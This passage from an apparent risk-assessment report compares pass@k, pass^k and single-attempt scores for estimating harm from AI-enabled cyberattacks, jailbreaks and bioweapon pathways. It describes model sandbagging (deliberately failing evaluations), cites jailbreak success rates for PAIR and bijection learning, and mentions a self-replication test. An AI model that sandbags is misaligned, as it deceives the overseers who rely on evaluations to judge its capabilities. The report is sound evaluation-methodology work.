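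The 9-in-10 rule can also make a model look too weak, because agents' success rates fall gradually as tasks get harder. On METR's curve, GPT-5 succeeds 90% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 10 minutes, but it succeeds at least half the time on tasks of up to 2 hours 17 minutes. Experts who assumed that it mostly failed beyond 10 minutes would probably underrate it on any step that allows retries.

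In their companion study of nine kinds of cyberattack, Murray and colleagues compared the best models of the time with a hypothetical model that could reliably do every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. The real models raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical one raised it significantly further. An analyst who mistook a high best-of-k score for reliable performance would therefore report the higher risk too early.

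### How far the choice moves one estimate

Anterola and colleagues put a success rate directly into their formula for a year's harm. For takeovers of large companies' networks, they assume 50,000 attacks a year without AI. They then assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 10%, or 5,000 attacks, and that each success does $4 million of harm. For the chance of success they use the model's 6 completions in 10 runs on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network:

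5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The table shows the effect of replacing the 0.6 with other figures. The last row uses the product of separate phase probabilities that Anterola and colleagues calculated for the same kind of attack.

| Figure used as the chance of success | Value | Estimated harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| pass@3 | 96.7% | $19.3 billion |
| Single-attempt score | 60% | $12.0 billion |
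| pass^3 | 16.7% | $3.3 billion |
| Product of phase probabilities | 8.4% | $1.7 billion |

The estimated harm is almost six times as high with pass@3 as with pass^3, and the gap grows with k. At k = 10, the estimate from the same ten runs would be $20 billion with pass@10 and zero with pass^10.

Only the single-attempt score fits this formula, because the 5,000 is a number of attacks. If attackers instead made three attempts at each company, pass@3 would be the right chance of taking over each one, but 5,000 attempts would cover only 1,667 companies. The estimate would then be $6.4 billion, assuming a second takeover of the same company did no further harm. Using pass@3 with all 5,000 attacks would count the retries twice and triple that estimate. The same mistake is possible in Murray and colleagues' method, which has a separate factor for the number of attempts each attacker makes. Retries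 at a single step do belong in the success rate, and a completed run on the range already includes them.

Sampling error matters about as much as the choice of score. The 95% range given earlier for the true success rate, 26% to 88%, would put the harm between $5.2 billion and $17.6 billion.

The choice of score has much less effect on the total for all cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues estimate $67.9 billion of additional harm a year across ten kinds of attack, including $18 billion from the two kinds whose estimates use the range result. Using pass@3 for both would raise the total to about $79 billion, and using pass^3 would lower it to about $55 billion. Both totals are far above $1 billion, the reference level they take from a California AI law. Most of the harm comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and fraud. If AI-assisted defence prevented 75% of the harm from these crimes,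 the total would fall to $30.7 billion, a bigger change than any choice of score would make.

All these inputs are the researchers' illustrative assumptions, so the comparisons are more informative than the dollar figures. The number of attacks is especially uncertain. In Murray and colleagues' study, nine security experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

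The choice of score matters more when a developer gives access only to vetted customers. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting excludes nearly all low-skilled attackers but fewer of the skilled ones. This assumption cuts the total to $0.32 billion, about half of it from the two kinds of attack that use the range result. Pass@3 would then give about $0.42 billion and pass^3 about $0.20 billion, a twofold difference, though both are below the $1 billion reference level.

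### The case for best-of-k

Evaluations may fail to draw out everything a model can do, because the evaluators put in too little effort or because the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect this to be a major cause of underestimated risk that would affect all their models at once.

Repeated attempts can reveal ability that a model shows only some of the time. Suppose a model deliberately fails 80% of its attempts at a task and succeeds at 90% of the rest. Its single-attempt score is 18% and its pass^3 is 0.6%, but its pass@10 is 86%, close to the 90% it scores when it tries. If the model deliberately fails every time, pass@k is zero for any k. More attempts are also a poor substitute for longer ones. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% on AISI's range when the token limit rose from 10 million to 100 million.

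A second argument is that attackers can choose whatever works best. Researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse) are having a similar debate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested two published methods, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 harmful requests. Both methods have adjustable settings, and papers often report a success rate for only one or a few combinations of settings.

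| Method and target model | Settings tested | Average setting | Best setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The usual headline figure is the success rate of the best setting. This overstates how well a method typically works. For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, it is five times the average. It also understates what a persistent attacker can get, because different settings succeed on different requests. Maple and colleagues conclude that papers should publish the result for every setting they test, along with the best result, the average, and the share of requests on which at least one setting worked.

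Their results also show why analysts should measure a best-of-k score where they can, rather than calculate it from an average. If the 36 settings had succeeded independently on Llama-3.1-8B, at least one would have worked on at least 63% of the requests. The actual figure was 43%, because some requests failed under nearly every setting.

The third argument is that if missing a dangerous capability is much worse than a false alarm, an assessor should prefer a score that errs on the high side. Anterola and colleagues' proposed threshold works this way, although they don't describe it as a best-of-k score. They would require stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero, by which they mean that the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. With the type of interval they chose, a single completion is enough to meet the threshold.

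The chance that a model crosses this threshold in n runs is therefore its pass@n. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would cross it 40% of the time in 10 runs and 95% of the time in 59. Anterola and colleagues want the number of runs, the token limit and the supporting software fixed in advance. This matters because a developer could lower the chance of crossing the threshold by running fewer tests. GPT-5.5, with 2 completions in 10 runs, would have crossed the threshold even though its estimated pass^3 was zero.

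But caution doesn't justify an arbitrary k. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a pass@1,000 above 99.99%, which describes a real threat only if someone could make 1,000 attempts.

### The case for all-of-k

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass@k where a person can pick the best of several outputs, and pass^k for agents that work without human supervision. For attacks, human supervision is only a rough guide to which metric fits, because an autonomous agent can retry after an error message shows that it failed, and a human operator can't undo an alarm set off by a failed attempt.

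The better argument for all-of-k is that best-of-k ignores failures that end the operation. Best-of-k assumes retries, so it can produce a false alarm for a closely watched target, where retries aren't possible. False alarms are harmful because restrictions on a model also affect people who use it to find and fix security flaws.

Ignoring these failures can also rank threats in the wrong order. The next table compares two hypothetical five-step attacks, using the earlier retry formula to calculate each one's true chance of success.

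| | Unmonitored servers | Well-defended bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt at a step (p) | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that a failure ends the operation (d) | 5% | 80% |
| pass@5 for one step | 99.0% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 for one step | 8% | 33% |
| Chance of completing all five steps | 85% | 40% |

The attack on the servers is twice as likely to succeed, but the single-attempt score, pass@5 and pass^5 all rank the bank attack higher. Switching from pass@k to pass^k doesn't fix the order, because both scores increase with p for a single task. Pass^5 is fairly close to the true chance of success for the bank, where most failures are final, but far too low for the servers. An assessor needs to estimate d for each target and can then apply p^m only to the steps where failure is final.

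### Matching the score to the threat

Neither argument holds for every pathway. The next table applies the four earlier questions to four threats. The answers are typical and could change with the target.

| Threat | Does one failure end it? | Can the attacker notice and undo a failure? | How many campaigns are possible? | What does harm require? | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a chatbot | Rarely | Usually | Very many | One success | pass@k |
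| Taking over unmonitored networks | Rarely | Often | Many | One takeover | Single-attempt score for the whole attack, with the number of attacks counted separately |
| Staying hidden in a monitored network for a year | Often | Rarely | Few | An unbroken record | pass^k, with one success for each day |
| Making a biological weapon | Sometimes, if scarce material is lost | Often only after days | Few | One completed process | Chance of completing the whole process |

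Best-of-k fits jailbreaking well, but an attacker who can see that a model has answered may not be able to tell whether the answer is correct. For an attacker who wants working laboratory instructions, the best of ten answers helps only if they can recognise it.

Pass^k suits long-term hiding for the opposite reasons, but it does not suit the break-in that comes first. An assessment of the whole operation would use pass@k for the break-in and pass^k for the hiding, then multiply the two.

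For biological weapons, neither score can make up for the lack of data. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, is still hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, and has been validated by other researchers, so they decline to set a numerical threshold.

### Why a low pass^k gives little warning

If a pathway needs 50 successes in a row, pass^k stays close to zero through most of an agent's improvement and then rises steeply.

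| Success rate of one attempt (p) | Failure rate | pass^50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | practically 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 95% |

When an agent's success rate per attempt (p) rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its failure rate falls from 50% to 10%, but an assessor who tracks only pass^50 would see almost no change. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, pass^50 rises from 0.5% to about 60%.

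If the length of task that agents can handle keeps doubling every 4.2 months, that last improvement would take about 14 months with a constant failure rate within each task, or about two years if the failure rate declines as tasks go on, in the way Hamilton's results suggest. A single release can bring much faster improvement. In the self-replication test described earlier, the success rate rose from 16% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 81% for Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later. If every attempt had the same chance of success, pass^3 would have gone from 0.4% to 53%, though the single-attempt score of 16% was already a reason for concern.

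Pass@k has the opposite problem. Pass@50 reaches 50% when an agent succeeds on only 1.4% of attempts, and 92% when it succeeds on 5%. It shows early that a capability has appeared, but soon gets too close to 100% to show further progress. For most of the range in between, the failure rate is more useful. A fall from 10% to 5% is easy to see, and an assessor can calculate what pass^k would be if the next model halved the failure rate again or cut it to a tenth.

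An assessor can get an even earlier warning from the number of steps a model completes, while all three scores for the whole attack are still zero. Anterola and colleagues list results for successive models on the 32 steps of The Last Ones. GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, though with a smaller token limit than the later models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16. None of these models finished the attack. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 averaged about 22 steps in April 2026, and both finished it in some runs. An assessor who followed the step counts would have had several months' notice but little idea of the exact date, because OpenAI's models went from about 11 steps to 22 between February and April.

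### What evaluators should report

Some evaluators already use pass^k to measure safe behaviour. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents notice that an ordinary, harmless-sounding request would lead them to cross a safety boundary. Each agent attempts each task five times, and its safety pass^5 is the share of tasks with no violation in any attempt. A low pass^k is a warning here because success means avoiding harm, but it is reassuring when success means causing harm, so readers need to know which kind of success a score measures.

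The standard for safe behaviour may also need to be much higher than five attempts can establish. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Five violation-free attempts at a task can't rule out a violation rate as high as 45%.

A search of one preprint server found no paper that reports pass^k for a hazardous capability. The search did not cover developers' system cards or evaluators' own reports, which may include such figures. The closest equivalents described so far are the 80% time horizons from METR and AISI, and AISI's counts of completed runs. Readers can calculate pass^k from those counts.

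Evaluators therefore don't need to agree on one score. They need to publish enough detail for readers to calculate the one that fits a particular threat:

- the number of attempts (n) and successes (c) for each task, not only an average over tasks
- whether the attempts were independent, including whether agents could share information or find accounts and files left by earlier runs
- the number of failed tries at each step, and which of them would have ended a real operation
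- whether people or software defended the target, and whether they could remove the intruder or only record what happened
- results for the whole attack as well as for separate steps, including where each unfinished run stopped and which stages the test left out
- the token limit, the supporting software and every setting tried, with the results for each
- refusals, counted separately from failures, because a refusal says little about what the agent could do with its safeguards removed

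Most of this takes little extra effort, because evaluators already have the records of each run. Maple and colleagues make the same point about jailbreaks, since anyone who reports the best setting must already have tested the others. Judging which failures would have ended an operation takes more work, and evaluators may need a security team to review the logs.

That review can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent completes a ten-step attack on an undefended range in all ten runs, and so scores 100% on all three measures. The logs contain 100 successful tries at individual steps and 100 failed ones, a success rate of 50% per try. The security team judges that 10 of the 100 failures would have alerted a real defender and ended the attack. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the agent would complete the attack on a defended network about 39% of the time.
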